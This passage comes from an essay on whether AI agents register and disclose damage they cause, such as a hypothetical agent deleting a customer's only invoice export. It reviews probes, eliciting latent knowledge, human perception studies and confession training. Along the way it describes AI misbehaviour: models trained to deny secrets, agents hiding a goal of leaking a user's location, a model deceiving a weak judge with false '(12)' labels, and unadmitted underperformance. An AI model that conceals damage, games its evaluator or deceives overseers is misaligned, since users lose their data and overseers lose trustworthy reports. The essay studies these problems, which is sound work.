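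"Did not disclose" is a reasonable description of a fading signal if training has taught the last layers to suppress a certain kind of admission, but it is misleading if the model ran out of layers or fell back on "no" because the question was unfamiliar. The experiments so far don't establish which of these happens.

### Separate directions for knowing and saying

A model might also represent whether something is true separately from whether to say so. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked for this separation using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. Models often invent answers to the unsolvable ones.

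The researchers trained two linear probes on the same activations from each of seven models. The knowledge probe learned to predict whether the problem was solvable. The verbalisation probe learned to predict whether the model's written answer treated it as solvable, as judged by another language model. The knowledge probes had AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.87, and the verbalisation probes from 0.83 to 0.94.

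The cosine of the angle between the two probes' weight vectors ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that both probes relied on the same direction and about 0 would mean that the directions were unrelated. Some of the gap below 1 is probably noise, since two imperfect probes for the same thing would not have identical weights. The lowest cosine came from Llama 3.1 8B, which also had the weakest knowledge probe.

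When Xiros and colleagues then warned the models that a problem might be unsolvable, the models admitted this more often, and the verbalisation probe's verdict changed much more often than the knowledge probe's. In Gemma 4 31B, the stronger of two warnings changed only the verbalisation verdict for 55.2% of the unsolvable problems and only the knowledge verdict for 8.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that the warning mainly affects what the model says and leaves its internal assessment largely unchanged.

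The design of the probes makes this result less surprising. Xiros and colleagues trained them on activations from all the prompts together. A problem has the same solvability label whatever the prompt, so training favoured a knowledge probe whose output doesn't depend on the warning. The verbalisation label changes whenever the model's answer changes, and the verbalisation probe reads activations from the text in which the model gives that answer, so it may be responding to words such as "no solution exists". Training both probes without the warnings and reading the activations before the model writes anything would be a better test.

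Also, the knowledge probe was trained on the correct answers rather than the model's beliefs, so it may have detected features of a problem, such as a missing number, that the model never combined into a judgement that the problem is unsolvable.

If the separation is real, it is the closest of these mechanisms to the everyday idea of knowing something and not saying it. The invoice agent would have one direction for whether the export is gone and another for whether its answer will say so, and a prompt could shift the activations along the second but not the first. It would then be fair to say that the agent "did not disclose" the loss, if causal tests showed that the model used the first direction as information about the loss. Those tests still wouldn't show that the agent had weighed whether to tell the user.

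### Models trained to deny

In some experiments, researchers train a model to have information and deny having it, so they know that it does both. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three types of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. A third gives advice suited to a user of one sex but claims not to know the user's sex.

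The third type most resembles case C. In one version, the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on 500 personal questions, on topics such as health and daily life, with answers that made sense only if the user was a woman. They never told the model that the user was a woman. They also trained it to keep the secret when asked questions designed to draw it out. On new questions whose right answer depended on the user's sex, the model did about as well as one that had the fact in its prompt, so it was using the information. But when a user asked, "Just between us, what's my gender?", it replied that it had no information about that. In examples the researchers picked for clarity, the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder showed strong signs of "female" during the denial.

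"Did not disclose" is accurate here because the model uses the fact but was trained to deny having it. But the denial doesn't have to involve a plan to deceive, since the model learned it from examples, as it might learn any other style of answer.

Ordinary training can produce denials that nobody specifically trained for, such as an agent denying that it deleted a customer's files. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in his experiments, and that versions trained against refusals did better. Some of those versions also reported injections that had never happened. Removing a habit of denial can therefore produce false confessions as well as true ones, just as lowering the threshold for reporting does.

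Cywiński and colleagues had the most success with methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. One was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Another was to have it write the user's next message, since it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. Methods based on activations also helped, but less.

An auditor could try the same with the invoice agent by starting its answer with "The files I deleted by mistake were". These words presuppose a loss, so the agent would probably name some files even after a harmless run. The answers would be informative only if the agent named the invoices much more often after destroying the only copy than after the same clean-up on a server that held a second copy. Even that difference might arise only when the agent answers, as Antigravity's admission may have.

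## Can damage be registered partly or without attention?

Calling unreported damage either a detection failure or a disclosure failure treats noticing as all or nothing. Experiments on people suggest that noticing comes in degrees, and for the invoice export there are at least five:

| Degree | What it would mean for the invoices | How an auditor could test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the evidence | The deletion command and "0 invoices found" are in the agent's context | Read the transcript |
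| Encoded | The activations contain the information that the export is gone | Use a readout, with controls |
| Able to influence action | The information changes which steps the agent takes | Alter or remove the information and watch the agent |
| Stated with a hint | The agent names the loss after a clue | Compare the right clue with a wrong clue and with no clue |
| Stated unprompted | The agent's report mentions the loss | Read the report |

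An agent needn't pass through these stages in order. One of the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained used the fact that the user was a woman but denied knowing it. Another agent might name the loss when given a clue, even though the information had never affected any of its steps.

### Looking at something and missing it

Radiologists sometimes look straight at a tumour and don't report it. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains how they used the recordings to sort the misses into three types. In a search error, the eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, the reader looks at the nodule for longer and still doesn't report it.

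Kundel and Nodine set the boundary between a brief look and a long one at 600 milliseconds. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. On this account, the readers had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

Like a probe, this method uses something easier to measure as evidence of recognition. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, found that radiologists looked longest at spots they wrongly reported as nodules. A long look therefore doesn't show that a radiologist correctly identified the spot. The review also found that radiologists had usually looked at the nodules they missed.

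In the invoice case, the words "0 invoices found" are in the agent's context, so the question is what happened after the agent received them. SEAM's agents also made almost no search errors, since they nearly always opened the page that contained the crucial fact.

Experts can miss even something large and strange when they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes perhaps the best-known example in radiology, a 2013 study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe. In that study, 24 radiologists searched five sets of CT images for lung nodules, and the last set included a picture of a gorilla. Twenty missed the gorilla, although most of those 20 had looked directly at it. Other studies in the review used unexpected findings that matter to a patient's health, such as a large breast mass. An agent freeing disk space is in a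 similar position, since its task gives it no reason to look for lost invoices.

### Errors that people correct but don't report

People can also respond to an error that they don't report. In one common task, a light flashes to one side and the participant has to look the other way. The eyes often jump towards the flash first, and people notice only about half of these errors. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* describes an experiment in which participants immediately corrected 93.1% of the errors they didn't notice and 63.5% of those they noticed.

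The corrections suggest that the brain had registered the error, though the eyes may just have been completing, a little late, the movement that the participant had planned all along. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) mention in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* that the brain plans such a movement by where the eye should end up, which is the same even if the eye first goes the wrong way. Case C raises a similar doubt, because the agent may avoid steps that would fail, yet not have registered that it destroyed anything. The unnoticed errors also had little effect on what participants did next. People usually slow down after an error, but Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found no slowing after errors that participants hadn't noticed.

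They also recorded electrical activity from 12 students' scalps during the task. An early signal, called the error negativity, peaks less than a tenth of a second after a wrong response. It appeared whether or not the student noticed the error, while a later signal was much stronger after noticed errors. The result looked like a human version of case D, in which a readout detects an error and the person denies making one.

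Later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, counted eleven studies that replicated the result and six that found a stronger early signal after noticed errors. In their own experiment, participants judged after each response whether it had been correct, then bet money on that judgement. When they made an error but bet heavily that they were right, the early signal was about the same as after a correct response. When they bet little, the signal was medium, whatever they had answered.

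Shalgi and Deouell conclude that participants in earlier studies suspected many of their "unnoticed" errors but were too cautious to report them. The same problem arises with an agent's threshold for reporting a loss. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish weak evidence from a high threshold, but a bet gives some indication of how sure the person was.

People can also report errors that produce no early signal. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025), participants had to identify a letter in the middle of a row while ignoring the letters around it. On a third of the trials, the researchers hid the middle letter. Participants knew that an answer matching the surrounding letters was always wrong, so they could recognise an error without knowing the right answer. Most of them managed to report such errors without an early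 signal. A probe trained on one kind of error signal might similarly miss damage that an agent could report through a different process.

### Describing something one denies noticing

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested how much people can tell about something they deny noticing. Their five experiments, with about 25,000 people, are the largest set on inattentional blindness. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross for a fifth of a second, near the edge of the display. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 107 of the 374 participants said no. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50%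 expected from guessing.

A minority who saw the line clearly could have produced this result. If they made up 27% of the 107 and the rest guessed, the group would have been right about 64% of the time. Nartker and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment that also asked people how confident they were. The 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance, with a score equivalent to about 60% correct.

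The effect was much weaker when an object moved across the screen for five seconds while participants counted how often some squares bounced. In the largest such experiment, people who denied noticing the object scored the equivalent of about 52% correct for its colour and 55% for its shape. They couldn't reliably tell which side it had been on.

One interpretation compares these results to blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess better than chance about objects there. Researchers usually take this to mean that the brain processes these objects without the person consciously seeing them, although some dispute that. Nartker and colleagues accept that something similar could be happening in their experiments, but think it more likely that participants saw something and were cautious about saying so. Participants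 might doubt that what they saw counted as unusual, or worry that admitting it would suggest they had neglected the task.

To measure this caution, Nartker and colleagues asked the same question of people whose screens had shown no extra object. In the last experiment, 7% of them said they had noticed something, while 29% of those who had been shown an object said they hadn't. In the signal-detection model, these rates put the two bell curves 2 standard deviations apart, as in the invoice example, with a threshold of about 1.45. An unbiased threshold would be 1, so participants were biased towards "no".

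That bias explains why people might deny something they saw, but it doesn't show that they consciously saw it, because a threshold could also apply to unconscious evidence. Nartker and colleagues call this part of their conclusion tentative. People may also see the object and forget it before being asked about it, as one of SEAM's agents lost its own warning about the paraffin ointment. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since the group could still answer questions about the object.

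### Available and accessible memory

Psychologists who study memory call information available if a person has stored it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it at a given moment. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested this distinction on 929 high-school students. The students heard lists of words, each preceded by the name of its category, such as "crimes" before "treason". Half then wrote down the words they remembered on a blank sheet, and the other half did so on a sheet that listed the categories.

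On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled about 36 words on average, while students given blank sheets recalled about 16, a difference of 19.8 words, or 126%. Both groups had heard the same list in the same way, so the students with blank sheets had presumably stored many words that they couldn't retrieve. Guessing explains little of the difference. On one of the other lists, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average, and guessing would account for only about 0.16 correct words among those.

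A single recall test is also a poor guide to what somebody has stored. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving tested people on the same list three times in a row. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests.

### Words that a model can recognise but not produce

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Knowing Without Naming* whether language models also have information that is available but not accessible. They gave six open-weight models (7 to 72 billion parameters) the definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for each word 21 times. Depending on the model, 15–29% of the English words appeared in none of the 21 answers.

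The researchers then had the models choose each word from four options, shown in four different orders. Among the English failures with a clear result, the models recognised about eleven words for every one they didn't. But a model can pass this test by choosing whichever option best fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, the four models they tested consistently chose the replacement in 29–41% of English cases. Tulving and Pearlstone had raised a related objection to recognition tests, which give people the whole word instead of making them produce it.

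A stronger test gives the model only the first letter of the missing word. When Qwen2.5-72B read a definition of "unilateralism", it answered "isolationism" all 21 times. Told that the word began with "u", it gave the right answer in 20 out of 20 attempts, but it never did when given a wrong letter. Across all six models, the right first letter helped the models produce 61.6% of the missing English words, compared with 11.2% when they made another 20 attempts without a clue and 4.8% when they were given a wrong letter. In Chinese, giving the first character raised the share from 4.5% to 34.3%.

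The 11.2% shows how little a series of failures proves. After 21 failures, a word could still have up to about a 14% chance of appearing in any one attempt. Similarly, an agent that denies the invoice loss 21 times may still be able to report it.

The results also fit better with the idea that models have words to varying degrees than with a division between words they have and words they lack. When given the first letter, the models produced 63% of the English words they had recognised, but also 49% of those they hadn't.

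It is less clear whether the letter helps the model retrieve a stored word or lets it search for any word that starts with that letter and fits the definition. Xia and colleagues compared the right words with wrong ones that fit the definition about equally well. In English, the first letter brought out the right word 29 percentage points more often, which suggests retrieval, but the estimate comes from only 44 items and has a large uncertainty. In Chinese there was almost no difference.

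Clues also barely helped with other kinds of fact, such as capital cities, multiplications and chemical elements. They recovered 2.0% of the missing answers, compared with 1.3% for wrong clues. The large effect on words may therefore not carry over to an event such as a deletion, and an auditor would have to test that separately.

### Asking the model or measuring it

The models' own reports did not distinguish the two kinds of failure. Xia and colleagues let each model answer that the word was on the tip of its tongue or that it didn't know the word. After a failed attempt, models gave the tip-of-the-tongue answer about equally often for words they could recognise and words they couldn't (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no difference; uncertainty range 0.75 to 1.50). In a wider comparison of 14 models, the number of these answers on the English words ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468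 for Mistral 7B. The difference seems to reflect the models' styles of answering more than their ability to recognise words. An agent's statement that it has nothing more to report could be just as uninformative.

Xia and colleagues recommend measuring a model instead of asking it, but their probes, which used a model's activations to predict whether it would fail to produce a word, achieved AUROCs of only 0.58–0.72. The other five models' average failure rate on the same word was a much better predictor, at 0.86–0.93, and didn't use the model's activations. Much of what the probes detected was probably the word's difficulty. The probes also couldn't reliably distinguish failed words the model could recognise from those it couldn't, although each model had so few unrecognised English words that this test was weak.

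An auditor could make the same comparison for damage. If the record of other agents on the same clean-up predicts the loss as well as the probe does, the probe may be detecting that the task is risky rather than what this agent did. The auditor could avoid this problem by comparing runs of the same clean-up with and without a second copy of the export.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

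The human experiments support testing an agent in several ways, such as repeating the question, measuring its confidence and including runs without damage. They are less useful for explaining what happens inside the agent.

A person judging the arms of a cross has limited attention left for a red line. In a language model, "attention" means only the weights that heads use to copy information from earlier tokens. Each head has its own weights, so one can give "0 invoices found" a large weight while another gives it almost none. Information from those words can reach a later token only through these heads, so "registered without attention" has no straightforward meaning for an agent that later avoids or mentions the loss. A head's weights are more like a radiologist's gaze than like human attention, since they show where information came from but not whether the model recognised what it meant.

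The experiments on models also provide no evidence about experience. The dispute over inattentional blindness is about what people consciously see, and Xia and colleagues caution against treating "tip of the tongue" language as evidence that a model experiences anything.

The red line had disappeared by the time Nartker and colleagues asked about it, so people could do better than chance only by using something they had retained. The invoice agent, however, still has the deletion command and "0 invoices found" in its context. A correct answer may not show that it had already connected them, because the question or a clue could have prompted the connection, as SEAM's question just before the order may have done. Researchers could bring the test closer to the human one by blocking attention to those lines once the question arrives. If the agent could still name the lost invoices, and nothing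 else in its context revealed the loss, the information must already have reached its activations at later tokens.

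## Can a model be trained to report what it represents?

Clues and repeated questions can only draw out information that a model will already state under some prompt. Developers might instead train an agent to report any damage it has registered. But people have to grade the agent's reports during training, and they can't grade a report on damage they haven't found. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the general problem, which is usually shortened to ELK. Latent knowledge is what a model is said to know about the world but does not report.

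### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's devices while the owner watches through a camera. The system contains a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looked perfect.

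However, if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, its inferences must reflect the tampering somewhere, even though the footage doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They imagine training the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

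This training could produce two very different reporters, a direct translator or a human simulator. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of a single variable, the diamond's location. The direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the actions and the footage would believe, and reports that. It does not use what the predictor has inferred about the room.

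Whenever people can tell what happened, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score, so training on that score does not favour the direct translator. If people sometimes mark a right answer as wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Damage that auditors can find

An agent trained to report damage could learn the same shortcut. Instead of simulating the vault's owner, it would simulate its auditors, and report a loss only when they would find one. Suppose the agent has registered that it deleted the invoices, but the auditors skim a long transcript and pass over "0 invoices found":

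| What the agent deleted | Auditors' conclusion | Direct translator | Auditor simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | Nothing lost | Nothing lost | Nothing lost |
| A shared calendar, whose users complained | Calendar lost | Calendar lost | Calendar lost |
| The only invoice export, in a folder that looked like old output | Nothing lost | Invoices lost | Nothing lost |

Training only on runs like the first two can't distinguish between the reporters. Adding the third run, with the auditors' mistaken label, penalises the honest report and teaches the agent to deny the loss.

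The auditors can improve on this by planting the losses themselves. If they set up the server, as Kaya and colleagues set up their fictional shop, they can label the invoices as lost even if no reader of the transcript would notice. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar plan in which one person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then supplies the right answers. They object that a reporter could still learn to simulate a person who checks for every trick that people could think of. That reporter would miss tampering that depends on physics nobody understands.

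This objection is much less serious for the invoices, because people understand deleted folders. A thorough enough simulated auditor would report the loss. That report would be useful to the user, but it would come from rereading the transcript, so it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had registered anything at the time.

### What the predictor has to get right

Christiano and colleagues list conditions that together would strongly suggest a model knows a fact, but they don't define knowledge, and they say that none of the conditions is strictly necessary. The most important condition is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that this tracking improves the model's predictions.

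An agent that has only read "0 invoices found" might not meet this condition. The vault's predictor has to predict what the camera will show, whereas the agent receives the line as input and can continue without working out why the count is zero. It may predict that the next invoice command will also print zero, but it could do that by copying the earlier line.

A better test is to measure the probability the model gave to "0" just before the line appeared, which researchers can do even though the model didn't write the line. They could compare this with the same clean-up on a server that held a second copy of the export. If the model gave "0" a high probability only on the server where the invoices were gone, it had probably inferred the loss from the deletion. In the story, the agent treated the folder as old output, so it more likely gave "0" a low probability. That would be evidence that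 it hadn't inferred the loss by then, though it could still have done so afterwards.

To test whether a model had already connected the deleted folder with the missing invoices, researchers could ask it what the invoice program would print if someone restored the folder. If it had, it should predict that the invoices would reappear. But the question itself might prompt the model to make the connection.

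### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem into mathematical form. They describe the environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and add nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. They then define three terms:

- A variable is latent for someone who has to make a decision without observing it directly. In ELK, what matters is whether it is latent for the people asking the questions.
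- An answer is honest if it is the agent's best guess. If the agent observes o and answers that the variable Y has the value y, then Pr(Y = y | o) must be at least as high as the probability of any other value, according to the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer can be false.
- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting examples, and an algorithm that produces a trained agent from them.

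Under this definition, an agent can honestly deny most damage when damage is rare. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 runs contain damage, and the evidence inside the agent, x, averages 0 in harmless runs and 2 in damaged ones. Given x, the odds of damage are (10/990) × e^(2x − 2), so damage is more likely than not only when x is above about 3.3. An agent that always gave its best guess would deny damage in about 90% of damaged runs, and every denial would be honest, however well a probe could read x. Asking the agent for a probability would avoid this, but Friedl and colleagues note that such questions need a different definition of honesty.

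The first result is that if auditors make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward gives the auditors' answers instead of its own best guesses. Auditors who always overlook deletions in folders named "old" would have this effect, but occasional random slips might not.

The impossibility theorem covers the more hopeful case, in which the auditors never err during training but would err in some situation outside it. The proof has five main steps:

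1. Define two goals. One rewards the answer that is most probable given what the agent observes, and the other rewards the answer the auditors would give.
2. During training the auditors are always right, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals.
3. Imagine an agent that pursues the auditors' answer in every situation. Its behaviour in training is as good as an honest agent's.
4. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce this one.
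5. In a situation where the auditors err, this agent gives their wrong answer, even though its own model makes another answer more probable.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth step. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. By definition, then, a strategy that is indifferent among all the agents that do well might produce any of them, and the proof shows that they always include a bad one, a simulator of the auditors. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a bad agent is. Real training starts from a particular model and may strongly favour one kind of reporter, though the developers may not know which.

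In a small experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt included a label that described how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the trained model was given a new label, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. The results varied widely between nine runs that differed only in their random seed. In six, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users. An auditor could try the same method with labels that describe how much each auditor can see, and then ask the model for a report to an auditor who sees everything.

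### Looking beyond behaviour

The theorem also doesn't apply to strategies that examine the model's internals, because they can distinguish between agents that behave identically. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising reporters that do a lot of computation. This could favour the direct translator, which can look up an answer the predictor has already computed, over the human simulator, which has to reproduce a person's reasoning from scratch. But if the predictor describes the room atom by atom, finding the diamond in that description may take more computation than predicting what a person would think.

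In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to try. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, and describes a way to defeat each of the main families of proposals. One family rewarded reporters whose answers helped a second AI system, since true answers should be more useful than a person's guesses. A reporter could defeat this by hiding a code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

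Such counterexamples show only that a method can fail. Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works in the worst case, because they worry that milder methods will break down once AI systems outsmart people. A method that usually works would still be valuable to a developer who wants agents to report deleted files, and experiments can test whether a method is that reliable.

### Quirky models

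In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 small models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For addition, they trained the models to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's questions alone, where the truth and the model's answer coincide. The probes could therefore have learned to detect either one, just as a reporter could learn to translate or to simulate. On Bob's questions, where the two differ, probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between probes that follow Bob's answers and probes that follow the truth. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered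 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's false answers, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer could get a readout that matched the model's denial.

Mallen and colleagues also tested a detector that learned the normal activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It might have been reacting partly to the name, but it did worse on three data sets where the models answered similarly for both names, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

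These results are encouraging, because the probes usually found the right answer without any examples of the model answering falsely. But a probe gives the model no new access to its own states, and these models could already state the right answer when the name was Alice. The training on Alice's questions may also have made the truth easier to find than it would be in an ordinary agent. No one has a prompt like "Alice" that is known to make the invoice agent report its losses truthfully.

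### Training models to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained the model instead of examining it from outside. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gives a wrong answer and admits it when the user asks whether the answer was true. In the other half, it gives the right answer and confirms it.

They then tested the model as an agent on four long tasks. Its instructions included a secret second goal and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the agent had to plan a day trip and secretly share the user's location with an outside address. When asked afterwards whether it had hidden goals, the original model always said no. The trained model nearly always admitted them, and it falsely claimed a hidden goal in at most 1% of runs without one. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the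 task, while the original revealed none.

Honesty about school facts generalised a long way, but the model was reporting its instructions. The secret goal was written in its prompt, and the model described that goal whether or not it had achieved it. An agent that had deleted the invoices by mistake would have no such sentence to repeat. Li and colleagues also had the trained model answer questions about transcripts that the original model had produced. It detected hidden goals almost as well, so it didn't need to have done the work itself. The training evidently made the model state something it could already read in its context.

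Some of the effect may also come from disobedience. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the trained model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this disobedience contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to training agents to report damage. Using questions that the model reliably got wrong, they trained one version to label its answers according to the truth and another to label them according to what the model apparently believed. The first version mostly stopped admitting hidden goals, while the second largely kept admitting them. If this carries over to damage, auditors who label every loss correctly could still teach an agent to contradict its own picture of events, because it would learn to confess to losses it had not registered.

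### Confessions

OpenAI's confession training prompts the model, after its main answer, to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any doubts. A separate judge model scores this confession only for honesty, without being told whether the answer complied.

Like the auditors in the theorem, the judge can be fooled. OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which often deceived the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these still became more accurate during training, until the model confessed nearly every failure.

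Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by arguing that verifying an honest admission is easier than finding the failure. Even a weak judge can check a sentence's length once the model has pointed out that it is wrong. The theorem about predictable mistakes assumes that the agent's answer doesn't influence the evaluator's conclusion, but an admission that directs the judge to the evidence does influence it.

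Whether honesty is rewarded more than a false claim still depends on how often the judge catches false claims. If the judge catches them with probability c and accepts true admissions with probability v, honesty is rewarded more when v > 1 − c. In Barak and colleagues' example, the model can trick the judge half the time, so the judge must accept true admissions more than half the time. A judge that notices only 2% of missing invoice exports would have to accept more than 98% of true admissions. It might well accept an admission that names the folder and the file, but honesty would then be rewarded at most two percentage points more often than silence, which is a weak incentive.

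Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed much less. If training had only made the model more willing to confess, false confessions would probably have increased too, so the model seems to have become better at using information it already had. A test of deliberate underperformance was an apparent exception. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well.

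The format also limits what a model reports. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly to what the developers ask about and leave out what they didn't think to ask. The invoice agent could go through "free disk space" and "keep the server running", mark both as done, and never mention the export.

### New access or a new habit

A model writing a confession can draw on its activations from the original task, including any information in them that it never put into words. Barak and colleagues hope this makes confessions more accurate, but they had not yet tested whether a model writes more accurate confessions for its own transcripts than for another model's. This access comes from the model's architecture rather than from confession training, though the training may teach the model to use it.

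Some evidence suggests that models can be trained to report what they represent. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to predict aspects of their internal processing, such as the effect of altering particular activations. A model's explanations of itself were more accurate than those given by other models with the same kind of training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this advantage follows from the architecture, since a model computes in its own format while another model has to translate it first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also cites an experiment with a negative result, in which models were no better at predicting how random their own word choices were than at predicting this for other models.

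An auditor needs to know whether a report depends on what the agent registered. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can produce self-reports that bypass the internal signal they are supposed to describe. An agent trained to report losses might similarly learn that big clean-ups often end badly, and report a loss after every big clean-up, whether or not it registered one. The researchers fixed the problem by intervening on the model during training. Reporting some signals also required changes at the point in the text where the model gives its report. They interpret this as a sign that the signals weren't accessible there before, so training may have given the model new access.

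In the invoice example, a developer could strengthen or remove the agent's internal signal of a loss while leaving the transcript unchanged, and reward the agent when its report changed accordingly. The agent could then no longer earn the reward by rereading the transcript or by reporting a loss after every big clean-up. But the developer would first have to find the signal with a probe or another readout, and if the readout tracked something other than the loss, the agent would learn to report that instead.

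## When does an agent count as knowing about the damage?

Developers who want an agent to report all the damage it knows about need some idea of what counts as knowing. Friedl and colleagues point out that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge. For their impossibility theorem, they represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world. That is enough for a proof, but an auditor would still need a way to find those beliefs in a real agent.

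The theories differ on cases C and D. In both, a probe signals that the invoices were lost and the agent denies the loss. In C, the agent also avoids every step that needs invoices. We assume that a careful removal test on C has shown that the information the probe detects causes this avoidance.

### Knowledge as carried information

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) presents the theory that most readily lets probe results count as evidence of knowledge. A signal carries the information that a claim is true if the claim's probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but lower given that knowledge alone. For example, a working fuel gauge that reads half carries the information that the tank is half full. Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by such information, so a driver who believes the tank is half full because of the gauge knows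 it, but one who guesses correctly doesn't.

If carrying information were enough for knowledge, the agent in D would know about the loss whenever its activations carried that information. But they carry it only if they make the probability of a loss 1. In the earlier example of rare damage, an alarm from the probe raised the probability of damage only from 1% to about 8%, so the alarm didn't carry the information that anything was lost. Even a perfect readout of the activations is limited by the text they come from. The deletion command and "0 invoices found" don't guarantee a loss if the agent can't rule out a second copy of the export.

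Dretske also requires a belief, and a belief has to single out its content. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" singles out one fact, while a photograph that shows coffee in the cup also shows the cup's shape, its colour and how full it is. The agent's context is more like the photograph, and a probe that recovers the loss from the activations may be doing the singling out itself. On Dretske's full theory, then, a successful probe doesn't settle whether the agent in D knows anything. The case for knowledge is stronger for the agent in C, provided that the state that causes its detours is about the loss and not just about invoice commands that fail.

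### States that are cut off from reasoning

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) uses the term "subdoxastic" for states that carry information and help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. Fluent speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, probably by relying on stored information about rules they can't state. Similarly, the visual system measures small differences between the images in the two eyes, while the person notices only that one thing looks closer than another.

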